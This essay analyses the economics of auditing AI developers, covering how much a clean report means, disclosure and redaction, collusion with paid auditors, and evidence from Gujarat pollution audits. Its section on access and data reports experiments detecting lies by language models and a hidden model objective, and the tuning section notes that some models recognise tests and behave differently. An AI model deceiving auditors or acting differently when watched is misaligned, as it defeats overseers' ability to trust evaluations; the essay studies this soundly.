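Most importantly, an auditor with a mission still needs money for computing and salaries. Suppose developers make 40 releases a year and a nonprofit has $20 million to spend on examinations. At $2 million each, it can examine only ten releases, or 25%, however much its staff care. A developer that cuts corners saves $40 million and expects to lose only about $19 million, so developers cut corners on all 40 releases. The nonprofit finds about five of the flaws and may get some of them repaired, but it deters nobody. Limited access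 could also weaken deterrence by lowering d.

The paradox of penalties doesn't apply to this nonprofit, because money, rather than lack of interest, limits how much it audits. If a bad report cost developers $400 million, the nonprofit could deter them by examining just over 20% of releases, which it could afford.

Donors can also weaken the incentive to look. If they give mainly to evaluators that make headlines, they are in effect paying a bounty for finding problems, and an evaluator that spends $2 million showing that a model is sound will find it harder to raise the next $2 million. Donors could avoid this by agreeing to fund a fixed number of examinations over several years, whatever the results.

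## What can the public infer from a clean report?

An honest auditor will mostly publish clean reports, because most models will either have no serious flaw or have one the auditor misses. A reader of a clean report can't tell which is the case, but can work out how likely each is.

Suppose 30% of new models have a serious flaw. The auditor reports a problem with half of the flawed models (d = 0.5) and with a tenth of the sound ones (f = 0.1). Out of 1,000 models, 300 have a flaw, and the auditor gives 150 of those a clean report. It also gives a clean report to 630 of the 700 sound models. So 150 of the 780 models with clean reports, or about 19%, have a serious flaw. This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the chance of a flaw before the audit, the chance after a clean report is

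p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

The clean report lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 30% to 19%, which is useful but far from proof that the model is safe. A bad report would have been more informative, raising the estimate to 68%.

Eliminating false alarms would lower the chance of a flaw after a clean report only from 19% to 18%. Catching more flaws would help more, but the auditor would need to catch 89% of them to lower the chance to 5%. A second clean report would lower it from 19% to 12% if the second auditor's mistakes were independent of the first's. If the second auditor ran the same tests and missed the same flaws, the chance would stay at 19%.

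These figures assume that the auditor examined every model, but readers usually can't check how much effort it made. Suppose it examined only half of the models and gave the rest clean reports without testing them. It would catch a quarter of the flaws, and 225 of its 890 clean reports would go to flawed models. The chance of a flaw after a clean report would be about 25%, but readers who trusted the auditor would still think it was 19%.

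That difference can change a decision. Suppose a customer gains $1 million from using a sound model and loses $4 million from using a flawed one, so it should accept any model with less than a 20% chance of a flaw. Without an audit, it would refuse the model. After a clean report, it accepts, expecting to gain about $38,000 on average. But if the auditor actually looked only half the time, the customer loses about $264,000 on average, so the false reassurance leaves it worse off than if it had no report.

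### Why silence ought to be bad news

Sometimes a developer has an audit report and publishes nothing. In theory, this shouldn't help it.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, because buyers can count the apples later, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

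Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he hides, so he reveals everything, even though no law requires it.

If this reasoning applied to AI, a developer with a clean report would publish it, and readers would take silence to mean a bad report, and so a 68% chance of a serious flaw. Hiding a bad report would therefore gain the developer nothing. But few readers of AI audits are in the position of Grossman's or Milgrom's buyers. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, and Milgrom's can check even the salesman's claim that he has reported everything he knows.

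The public often doesn't know whether an audit took place. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's earnings. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, summarise his result that when some sellers have no information, sellers with bad information stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Suppose auditors examine half of all models, nobody outside knows which half, and developers publish the clean reports and hide the bad ones. Of every 1,000 models, 610 then have no published report, and 225 of those, or 37%, have a serious flaw, compared with 30% of all models. A developer hiding a bad report therefore looks only slightly worse than average. If auditors examine only one model in ten, the share of models without a published report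 that have a serious flaw falls to 31%.

Inconclusive audits have the same effect, even if everyone knows an audit took place. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose test shows low quality says nothing, and buyers can't tell him from a seller whose test was inconclusive. If half of all audits were inconclusive and developers never published those, a silent developer would again have a 37% chance of a flaw. Audits of AI systems can easily be inconclusive, because the auditor may run out of time or lack the access it needs.

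A developer can also refuse an audit. If it doesn't know whether its model is flawed, readers can learn nothing about the model from the refusal. If it does know, readers should be suspicious, but some developers with sound models also refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Suppose every developer with a flawed model refuses, along with half of those with sound models. A model whose developer refuses then has a 46% chance of being flawed, which is worrying, but the developer still has a plausible excuse. Asseyer and Weksler cite a 1983 result by Verrecchia that sellers with relatively poor results withhold them when disclosure is costly.

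Auditors could make silence more informative by announcing every audit when it begins and saying when it has ended. If no report followed, the public could then raise its estimate of the chance of a flaw to 68% instead of 37%, provided few audits were inconclusive. An auditor could also state whether the developer had withheld anything that would change the conclusion, which is close to the check that Milgrom's buyers can make.

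Grossman suggests a warranty for cases where buyers can't verify quality but can see when a product fails. A developer that believed its clean report could promise to compensate customers for specified failures, and customers could reasonably distrust a developer that refused. But this warranty wouldn't cover harm to people who aren't customers, or losses larger than the company could pay.

### Vetoes and redactions

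A contract may let the developer block a whole report or remove parts of it. The effect on readers depends largely on whether they can tell that something is missing.

Suppose first that the developer can veto publication and blocks every bad report. The clean reports it publishes are as reliable as before, with a 19% chance of a flaw. But a journalist who counted the published reports would find them all clean, and might wrongly conclude that auditors never find anything.

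When redactions are visible, readers see a black bar and can ask what is under it. If developers redacted only bad findings, readers would learn as much from a bar as from the finding. But some redactions are legitimate. If developers black out every bad finding and also the conclusions of a fifth of the clean reports for security reasons, a bar means a 48% chance of a flaw. The more often developers redact harmless material, the less readers can infer from a bar.

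Invisible redaction is much worse. If the developer can delete bad findings without leaving a trace, every report looks clean and readers learn nothing, so the chance of a flaw stays at 30%. Readers who don't know about the deletions will think it is 19%. If the developer deletes only half of the bad findings, the true figure is 25%, the same as when the auditor looked only half the time, because readers see the same clean report whether the auditor missed a flaw or the developer removed it.

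The table shows what a fully informed reader would conclude when the auditor has found a problem.

| Arrangement | What readers see after a bad finding | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor publishes everything | The finding | 68% |
| Veto, and readers know the audit took place | Nothing | 68% |
| Veto, and readers know only that half of all models had an audit | Nothing | 37% |
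| Visible redaction of all bad findings and a fifth of clean ones | A black bar | 48% |
| Invisible redaction of all bad findings | A clean report | 30% |

A veto over the report could make models safer, though it would leave the public with worse information about them. A developer that would otherwise refuse an audit for fear of the outside reaction might agree to one if it could block a bad report, and might then fix the problems the auditor found.

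Developers can also mislead by highlighting only their best results. Milgrom considers buyers who can take in only a few of the available results. The seller shows them his best ones, and sensible buyers assume that each missing result is no better than the worst one they can see. If a developer has 40 test results and puts five in its launch announcement, readers should assume that the other 35 are no better than the weakest of the five. Someone who takes the five as typical will overestimate the model.

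### How little a pass can mean

An auditor that knows a great deal and is free to publish may still choose to reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that in many settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

Suppose a certifier charges sellers to assess their products, which are worth anything from 0 to 100, evenly spread. Each seller knows the value of his own product. If the certifier publishes exact values, it earns most by charging 50. Only the half of sellers with products worth more than 50 will pay, so it earns an average of 25 per seller. If it instead gives the same pass to everyone who pays, buyers assume that a product without a pass is worthless and pay 50, the average value, for a product with one. Every seller is then willing to pay almost 50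 for the pass. The certifier earns nearly twice as much, but buyers learn nothing about a product's value from its pass, because every seller has one.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show that a certifier charging a flat fee must report results imprecisely to maximize its profit, whereas one whose fees vary with the result can earn just as much while revealing everything.

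A nonprofit such as METR has no profit motive to follow Lizzeri's strategy. But anyone reading a passing result still needs to know what standard was required and who failed. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that award only a pass or fail, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A pass doesn't help a customer choose between frontier developers if they all have the same one.

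A rough grade can be better than a precise one if more companies agree to be graded. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a certifier that sets its own standard chooses a precise test and charges so much that only some sellers buy it. A regulator can leave the market better informed by requiring a less precise test that every seller buys. Asseyer and Weksler point out that credit agencies grade bonds on a scale of about 20 steps, but only about half of American municipal bonds are sold with a rating. The Energy Star label has three possible outcomes and covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. Likewise, a simple AI test that all frontier developers accepted might be more useful than a detailed review that only one would allow, as long as some models could fail the test.

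### Access, data and computing

The detection rate depends on what the auditor can examine and how much testing it can do. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied the auditors' access to the model's internals, the number of queries the auditors could make, and the size of the auditor networks, which stood in for computing power.

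The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access hardly mattered, because this difference can be estimated from the model's outputs. More queries and larger networks reduced the error by up to 0.10, while more access reduced it by at most 0.03.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made or how much computing power it had. It did better only when it could see the model's raw scores and hidden layers (the intermediate steps of the model's calculations).

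The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers averaged 0.90. Those given one hidden layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper access added little, and making the detector 25 times larger never added more than 0.035.

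An auditor can sometimes, but not always, make up for limited access with more data. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

Perhaps their most important result for readers of clean reports concerns unfamiliar lies. Detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. If the detectors' outputs follow bell curves and the auditor accepts a 10% false-alarm rate, d falls from about 98% to 25%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model lies in the way the auditor is looking for. A clean report would lower that to about 1% if the kind of lie is familiar, but only to 26% if it is unfamiliar. This conversion is rough, and the lies came from a benchmark rather than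 a real audit. But the result suggests that a statement such as "we found no deception" is hard to interpret unless the auditor explains what kinds of deception it could have recognised.

Limited time and scope also reduce what auditors can detect. In the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. Readers can't infer anything from a lack of findings outside those seven questions.

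### Tuning the model to the audit

So far d has depended on the auditor, but a developer can also lower it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the tests can change how the model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who can only send queries may then see a perfect score. Results may also mislead when the developer doesn't intend to cheat, since some language models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

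A company that misreports can also get a clean report if it can predict what the auditor will check. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that knew which of its reports an auditor would check. The company was honest in those reports and exaggerated in the others, so the auditor found no discrepancies. The company could no longer do this when the auditor chose the reports at random and kept the choice secret.

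A developer can also build a system that is hard to inspect. In *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (2022), Lambin and Raizonville model a firm that decides how explainable to make its algorithm, meaning how easily people can see why it behaves as it does. Explainability helps the firm find and correct its own misconduct. If explainability doesn't affect the auditor's ability to find misconduct, the threat of an audit always encourages the firm to invest in it. But if it also helps the auditor a great deal, the firm may deliberately make its algorithm more obscure.

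Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw and a bad report costs the developer $150 million. With readable logs of the model's work, the auditor catches 80% of flaws, and without them it catches 30%. The logs therefore add $22.5 million to the developer's expected losses from bad reports. The developer will keep the logs only if they are worth more than that in other ways, for example by helping its engineers find faults. If a bad report costs $400 million, the logs have to be worth more than $60 million. A stronger outside reaction to bad reports can therefore make developers harder to audit, because it gives them more reason to drop the logs.

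The auditor in Lambin and Raizonville's model is a regulator that can impose fines, but a developer that fears losing customers has the same reason to hide. Lambin and Raizonville suggest setting minimum standards of explainability or, in some cases, not auditing at all. A report-only auditor can't set standards, but it can tell readers that the logs were unreadable and that it would therefore have missed most flaws.

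Researchers have found that forcing firms to reveal how explainable their algorithms are can discourage explainability, because the regulator may audit most often where it expects an audit to succeed. AI evaluators could unintentionally create the same problem. A developer that gives them generous access will probably receive more bad reports than a secretive rival, so customers who simply count bad reports will punish the more open company.

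What an audit measures also matters. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator that sees only a simplified description of a complex algorithm. Descriptions that preserve the most information about the algorithm's average behaviour are generally inefficient, and the regulator does better by looking where the firm's interests differ from its own. For example, a lender that wants to make risky loans might underestimate the chance of default for its riskiest applicants, and a summary of all its predictions could easily miss this.

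The same can happen with a test of a language model. Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 requests, of which 100 ask for help with a cyberattack. The model handles every ordinary request correctly but helps with 60 of the attacks. Its overall score is still 99.4%. If strict safeguards against cyberattacks would annoy paying programmers, these are the safeguards the developer is most tempted to weaken, so the auditor should report the results for those 100 requests separately.

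### Is a weak audit worse than none?

Some people would rather have no audit than a weak one, because a weak audit lets a developer advertise safety that nobody has established. The first example supports this view. The customer would have refused an unaudited model, but it lost money because it trusted a careless auditor.

Other customers would use the model even without an audit. Suppose one accepts any model with less than a 40% chance of a flaw. A clean report doesn't change its decision, even when the report is wrong, but a bad report raises the chance to 68%, so it stops using the model. For this customer, even the auditor that looks half the time is useful, because it still catches a quarter of the flaws. Many businesses already use models that no outsider has examined thoroughly, so they are probably closer to this customer than to the cautious one.

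A legislature that was about to require stronger safeguards might decide that voluntary audits had made them unnecessary. If it overestimated those audits, the harm from going without the safeguards could easily outweigh the benefit of catching whatever flaws the audits found.

The usual reply is that an auditor can prevent false reassurance by stating the limits of its work. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless they know what access and methods the auditor had, and other researchers have proposed standard "audit cards" to record these details. In the running example, if the auditor disclosed that it had examined only half of the models, the cautious customer could calculate a 25% chance of a flaw and refuse. A reader who understands the limits can't be worse off on average for having the report, since she can ignore it.

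This reply holds for careful readers, but many people will see only a headline or the developer's own summary, such as Clearview AI's advertisement of perfect accuracy. A warning deep in the report probably won't do much to correct the impression left by a "pass" on the first page.

An auditor should therefore state the main limit in the same sentence as the result. "We found no way to make the model help with a cyberattack in two weeks of testing, without access to its internal workings" is less impressive than "the model passed", but much harder to misread. Better still, the auditor could report how many planted flaws it caught under the same conditions, which would give readers an estimate of d. If it caught three out of ten, few readers would take its clean report as proof of safety.

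## What changes when the developer chooses and pays the auditor?

The auditors described so far may have been lazy or short of money, but they published whatever they found. An auditor that depends on the developer for work also has a reason to withhold findings. The developer can reward silence without paying a bribe, by renewing the contract, buying another service from the auditor, or inviting it back to test the next model.

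### Paying for silence

Tirole illustrates the problem with a factory. A worker makes parts, an engineer checks a sample of them, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. The engineer can hide faulty parts but can't invent them, because the worker would challenge him. If the two can't make secret deals, the owner pays the engineer a flat wage and learns the truth. If they can, they share whatever extra the owner pays for good work, so the engineer never reports a fault and the owner would do better not to hire him.

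The auditor can still be useful if secret payments are wasteful. Tirole analysed this case in a 1992 essay, and Baliga restates the model. The model applies to the earlier example, in which a buyer pays 10 for something, or 6 if an auditor proves that it cost the supplier only 6 to make.

Suppose the auditor finds the proof. Showing it would cost the supplier 4, so the supplier will pay up to 4 to keep it hidden. But the two have to disguise the payment, and perhaps only half of its value reaches the auditor. The auditor can therefore get at most 2 for hiding the proof. The buyer can work this out too, so it promises the auditor a reward of 2 for showing the proof. The supplier can't beat that offer, so the auditor shows the proof.

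The buyer in this model prevents bribery by paying the auditor a reward, so when there is proof, the buyer spends 8 instead of 6. The buyer's average bill is 9.5, compared with 9 if the auditor were incorruptible and 10 if there were no auditor. If the whole of a secret payment reached the auditor, the reward would have to be 4, the average bill would return to 10, and the auditor would be worth nothing to the buyer. Rules against favours can therefore help even when people evade them, because evasion reduces how much of a favour's value reaches the auditor.

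A report-only auditor has no such buyer. If it finds that a developer cut corners, nobody has promised it a reward that matches what the developer could offer for its silence. It will publish only if it would lose enough in other ways by staying silent.

### How much does it cost to hide a finding?

Suppose the auditor loses R by hiding a finding, and a share s of what the developer spends on a favour reaches the auditor. The auditor will hide the finding only for a favour worth at least R, which costs the developer at least R / s. The developer will pay if that is less than L, its loss from a bad report.

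Suppose a developer saves $40 million by cutting corners and would lose $150 million from a bad report. The auditor catches half of careless releases and raises no false alarms. The developer can offer the auditor favours to hide a finding, but the auditor receives only a tenth of what the developer spends on them. If the auditor would lose $10 million by hiding a finding, the developer has to spend $100 million to make up for that loss. A developer that was caught would spend it, because a bad report would cost more. But since half of careless releases are caught, carelessness costs the developer $50 million on average, which is more than it saves, so it takes care. If the auditor would lose only $5 million, hiding a finding costs the developer $50 million. Carelessness then costs $25 million on average, so the developer cuts corners.

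The table adds some variations, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Case | R | s | L | What a finding costs the developer | Average cost of carelessness | Does the developer take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor has a lot to lose | 20 | 0.1 | 150 | 150 (published) | 75 | Yes |
| Auditor has something to lose | 10 | 0.1 | 150 | 100 (hidden) | 50 | Yes |
| Auditor has little to lose | 5 | 0.1 | 150 | 50 (hidden) | 25 | No |
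| Little to lose, costlier bad report | 5 | 0.1 | 300 | 50 (hidden) | 25 | No |
| Little to lose, more wasteful favours | 5 | 0.05 | 150 | 100 (hidden) | 50 | Yes |

With the original L and s, R must be at least $8 million to keep the developer careful and at least $15 million to get a finding published. If R is between these amounts, the developer takes care, but the public won't hear about any flaw the developer still misses.

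R / s is the lowest price the auditor would accept. An auditor that knows how much the developer stands to lose might hold out for nearly $150 million, and then carelessness would cost the developer almost as much as if the auditor had published. In Baliga's version, the supervisor has this bargaining power because he makes the offer. A developer that picks its own auditor is unlikely to pay so much, because it can avoid a greedy auditor next time.

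Where would an auditor's R come from? Part of it is conscience, and part is the risk of getting caught. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody leaks the hidden finding, and the auditor would then lose $50 million in future income. That gives an R of $10 million. If a strict confidentiality agreement halves the chance of a leak, R falls to $5 million, and in the example the developer stops taking care. (This assumes that the finding would be old news by the time it leaked, so that only the auditor suffered.)

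### Favours that cost the developer almost nothing

The favours discussed so far are expensive for the developer, but giving access again to an evaluator it has worked with before takes little more than some staff time, and may be very valuable to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put that access at risk.

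Suppose an auditor would lose $10 million by hiding a finding, but continued access is worth $5 million to it. The developer only has to make up the other $5 million through favours, which costs it $50 million. Carelessness then costs the developer about $25 million on average, so a developer that would have taken care now cuts corners. Giving the auditor other business can have the same effect. If a developer already planned to spend $20 million on security consulting and hires its auditor to do it, the auditor earns a profit at no extra cost to the developer.

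Tirole gives two reasons why such favours are hard to stop. First, a payment may leave evidence, but most other favours have an innocent explanation. A defence contractor that hires the official who used to supervise it can always say that he is very talented. Second, two sides that expect to deal with each other for years needn't discuss anything, because each can see how the other has behaved and respond. The developer knows what the auditor found, so it can tell whether the auditor kept quiet, while the public can't.

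For this reason Tirole thinks organisations may want to keep supervisors' relationships with the people they supervise fairly short. He mentions outside consultants, who have little time to build up an exchange of favours, but adds that they are expensive and often see less. AI companies would face the same trade-off if they had to change auditors every year. A new team might spend its first three months learning how the company's systems work, and there are few qualified teams to rotate.

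A developer may also pay an auditor to stop looking, rather than to hide something it has found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model. It could tempt an auditor of AI developers more than a deal to hide findings would. An auditor that runs only the easy tests saves money, has no damning file for an unhappy employee to leak, and can still write a report with no false statements.

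### Why heavier punishment may not help

In the table, when the auditor has little to lose, the developer pays $50 million to hide the finding whether L is $150 million or $300 million.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who use an auditor's reports in their contract with a manager. A larger punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the example, getting every finding published would require that the auditor lose at least $15 million by hiding one. If a bad report cost the developer $300 million, the auditor would have to lose at least $30 million. In arguing for heavy punishments and few inspections, Becker assumes that inspectors report what they find.

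The punishment still has to be large enough to deter carelessness. Kofman and Lawarree also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. In the example, L has to be at least $80 million even when the auditor is incorruptible. Above that amount, strengthening the auditor's position may be more useful than making a bad report more damaging.

Most of the money spent on rewarding auditors for reporting may go to people who would have reported anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, she has to reward every auditor who reports. Suppose one auditor in ten is dishonest, and a dishonest auditor will publish only for a reward of $15 million. For every ten findings, the principal pays $150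 million and gets one report she wouldn't have gotten without the rewards.

She might reasonably tolerate some collusion instead. If a dishonest auditor hides a finding for $50 million, and the developer doesn't know in advance whether its auditor will be honest, carelessness costs the developer an average of $70 million when a tenth of auditors are dishonest and $50 million when half are. Either amount is enough to make it careful. But a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a dishonest one, so even having nine honest auditors in ten no longer helps.

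The problem is worse if the principal can't commit to auditing. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can then be totally useless, and that even very stiff sanctions don't make auditing worthwhile. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the auditor receives the full value of any favour the developer gives. To get the evidence for a $150 million fine, a regulator then has to reward the auditor with $150 million, so it loses whatever it paid for the audit. A larger fine doesn't help, because the reward has to rise by the same amount. A regulator that could commit to auditing might accept this loss because audits deter carelessness, but one that decides case by case won't audit.

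Khalil and Lawarree treat the cost of collusion as the risk of later detection, and they find a reason to penalise chief executives when audit fraud occurs. This penalty targets the concealment rather than the original carelessness, so a developer can't escape it by hiding the finding. Suppose a developer's leaders face a 20% chance of exposure and a penalty equivalent to $300 million if they buy an auditor's silence. That adds $60 million to the expected cost of hiding a finding. Even with an auditor that has little to lose, hiding a finding now costs $110 million and carelessness costs $55 million on average, so the developer takes care.

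### When the auditor has only its word

Rewarding an auditor for showing proof works because the auditor can't forge the proof. If findings are soft information, which others can't verify, an auditor that learned nothing could claim to have found something and collect the reward. It could also demand a favour from the developer by threatening to file a false report.

Baliga shows that a buyer can sometimes get round this by asking two people the same question. In the supplier example, the buyer asks both the supplier and the auditor whether the auditor has learned that the cost is low. If both say yes, the supplier gets 6 and the auditor gets 2. If both say no, the supplier gets 10 and the auditor gets nothing. If they disagree, neither gets anything.

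The auditor can't gain by inventing a finding, because the supplier will contradict it. If the finding is real, the supplier would gain 4 if both denied it. But the auditor would lose 2, and because half of any secret payment is wasted, the supplier would have to pay 4 to make up that loss. So neither has a reason to lie, and the buyer pays 9.5 on average, the same as with hard evidence.

However, Baliga shows only that honest answers are stable, and other answers may be as well. If each expects the other to say no, neither gains by saying yes, because a lone yes means nobody gets paid. The supplier prefers that both say no, since it then receives 10. An auditor and a developer that have worked together for years could easily settle into this pattern.

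The scheme would be hard to apply to AI anyway. Someone would need the power to withhold payment from both the developer and the auditor. The developer would also have to know what the auditor knows, which it won't if the auditor has found a flaw nobody knew about. And honest experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is, so punishing the developer and auditor for disagreeing would encourage them to report the same view whatever they believed.

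In the same paper, Baliga suggests a simpler and perhaps more useful idea, that collusion becomes more wasteful as more people share the information. Suppose two auditors with separate contracts see the same evidence, and each would lose $5 million by hiding it. To get both to hide it, the developer would have to spend $50 million on each, and in the example the total of $100 million is enough to make the developer careful. This works less well if both auditors depend on the same cheap favour, such as access to the developer's next model.

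### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A developer that chooses its auditor may get a favorable audit without corrupting anyone, because it can hire several honest auditors and publish only the report it likes best.

Suppose again that 30% of models have a serious flaw, and that each auditor reports a problem with half of the flawed models and a tenth of the sound ones. A developer commissions up to three audits and publishes the first clean one. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a flawed model gets at least one clean report 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single audit, even though the individual auditors are equally accurate in both cases. A reader who knows about the practice should put the chance of a flaw after a clean report at 27%, while one who assumes there was a single audit will put it at 19%. The practice also weakens deterrence. If a bad report costs the developer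 $150 million, a single audit adds $60 million to the expected cost of carelessness, but three audits with a choice of reports add less than $19 million.

If a developer can learn which auditors are lenient, it can avoid paying for the extra audits. Auditors then compete to be lenient. An auditor can also undercut its rivals by doing less work, since a client that wants a clean report doesn't care whether anyone ran the tests. The theory of such markets is well developed, and Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012) is among the best-known contributions, but there is less evidence from real markets.

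Announcing every audit when it begins, as suggested earlier, would also make this kind of shopping visible. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Evaluators have started to write their own rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, covering model access, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

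### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, run alongside the same research team's test of extra government inspections. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

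*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that everybody involved said the audit reports were unreliable, despite strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator barely looked at the reports. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that should have cost up to $800 to carry out, and people said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

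Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
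- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges make surprise checks at some of these plants, to compare what the auditors reported with what the colleges found.

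Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them. This showed that auditors had changed their behaviour, and let the researchers rule out the possibility that the new system had simply attracted better auditors.

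In Gujarat, the same audit firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed. This is some evidence against the view, held by some psychologists, that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client. However, these auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so they had less of a relationship to overcome than an evaluator that tests all of a developer's models might have.

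Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group, mainly because of a fall in water pollution. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) This result is less certain than the change in reporting because it depends partly on extremely high readings at several comparison plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

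### Why did the plants clean up?

The plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them. But it kept its harshest measures for the worst cases, as in the inspection experiment. The chance of a closure warning or disconnection was under 10% for a plant less than 50% over the limit and over 70% for a plant at more than ten times the limit.

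The improvement followed the same pattern, with nearly all of it coming from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. So honest reporting mainly changed the conduct of plants that had a lot to lose from a bad report.

The experiment's finding about auditors' truthfulness applies more readily to a report-only auditor than its finding about the behaviour of those audited. Independent pay and random checks might well make AI auditors more truthful, whatever happens to their reports afterwards. Whether developers would then behave better depends on L, which a regulator supplied in the experiment.

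We also don't know which part of the new system produced the results, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without checks would let auditors take the money without doing better audits. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors at random is little use if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

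The evidence on the bonus for accuracy is weaker. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, exactly when the bonus began. Other things could have changed at the same time, so the timing suggests but does not prove that the bonus caused the jump.

The package discouraged collusion by using random assignment to take away the plant's main favour, next year's contract, and by using back-checks and bonuses to raise R. This took surprisingly little money. The best-paid auditors earned only $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. But the favour they were giving up was small too, since a plant's repeat business was worth less than $500 a year. An AI evaluator might have millions of dollars of future work at stake, and even a bonus of a few hundred thousand dollars wouldn't compete with that.

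Back-checks would also be harder to arrange for AI. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two teams that try to break a model may honestly find quite different flaws. A second team could repeat the first team's tests on a random sample, which would at least catch invented results, though not a team that had chosen easy tests.

The researchers roughly estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Tirole makes the same point about special police units that investigate the police.

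### Bond ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay a rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. A few agencies charge investors instead, so researchers can compare the two arrangements on the same companies.

In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies could disagree simply because they use different methods, but that less easily explains why the gap was larger where the issuer-paid agency had more to gain from pleasing its client.

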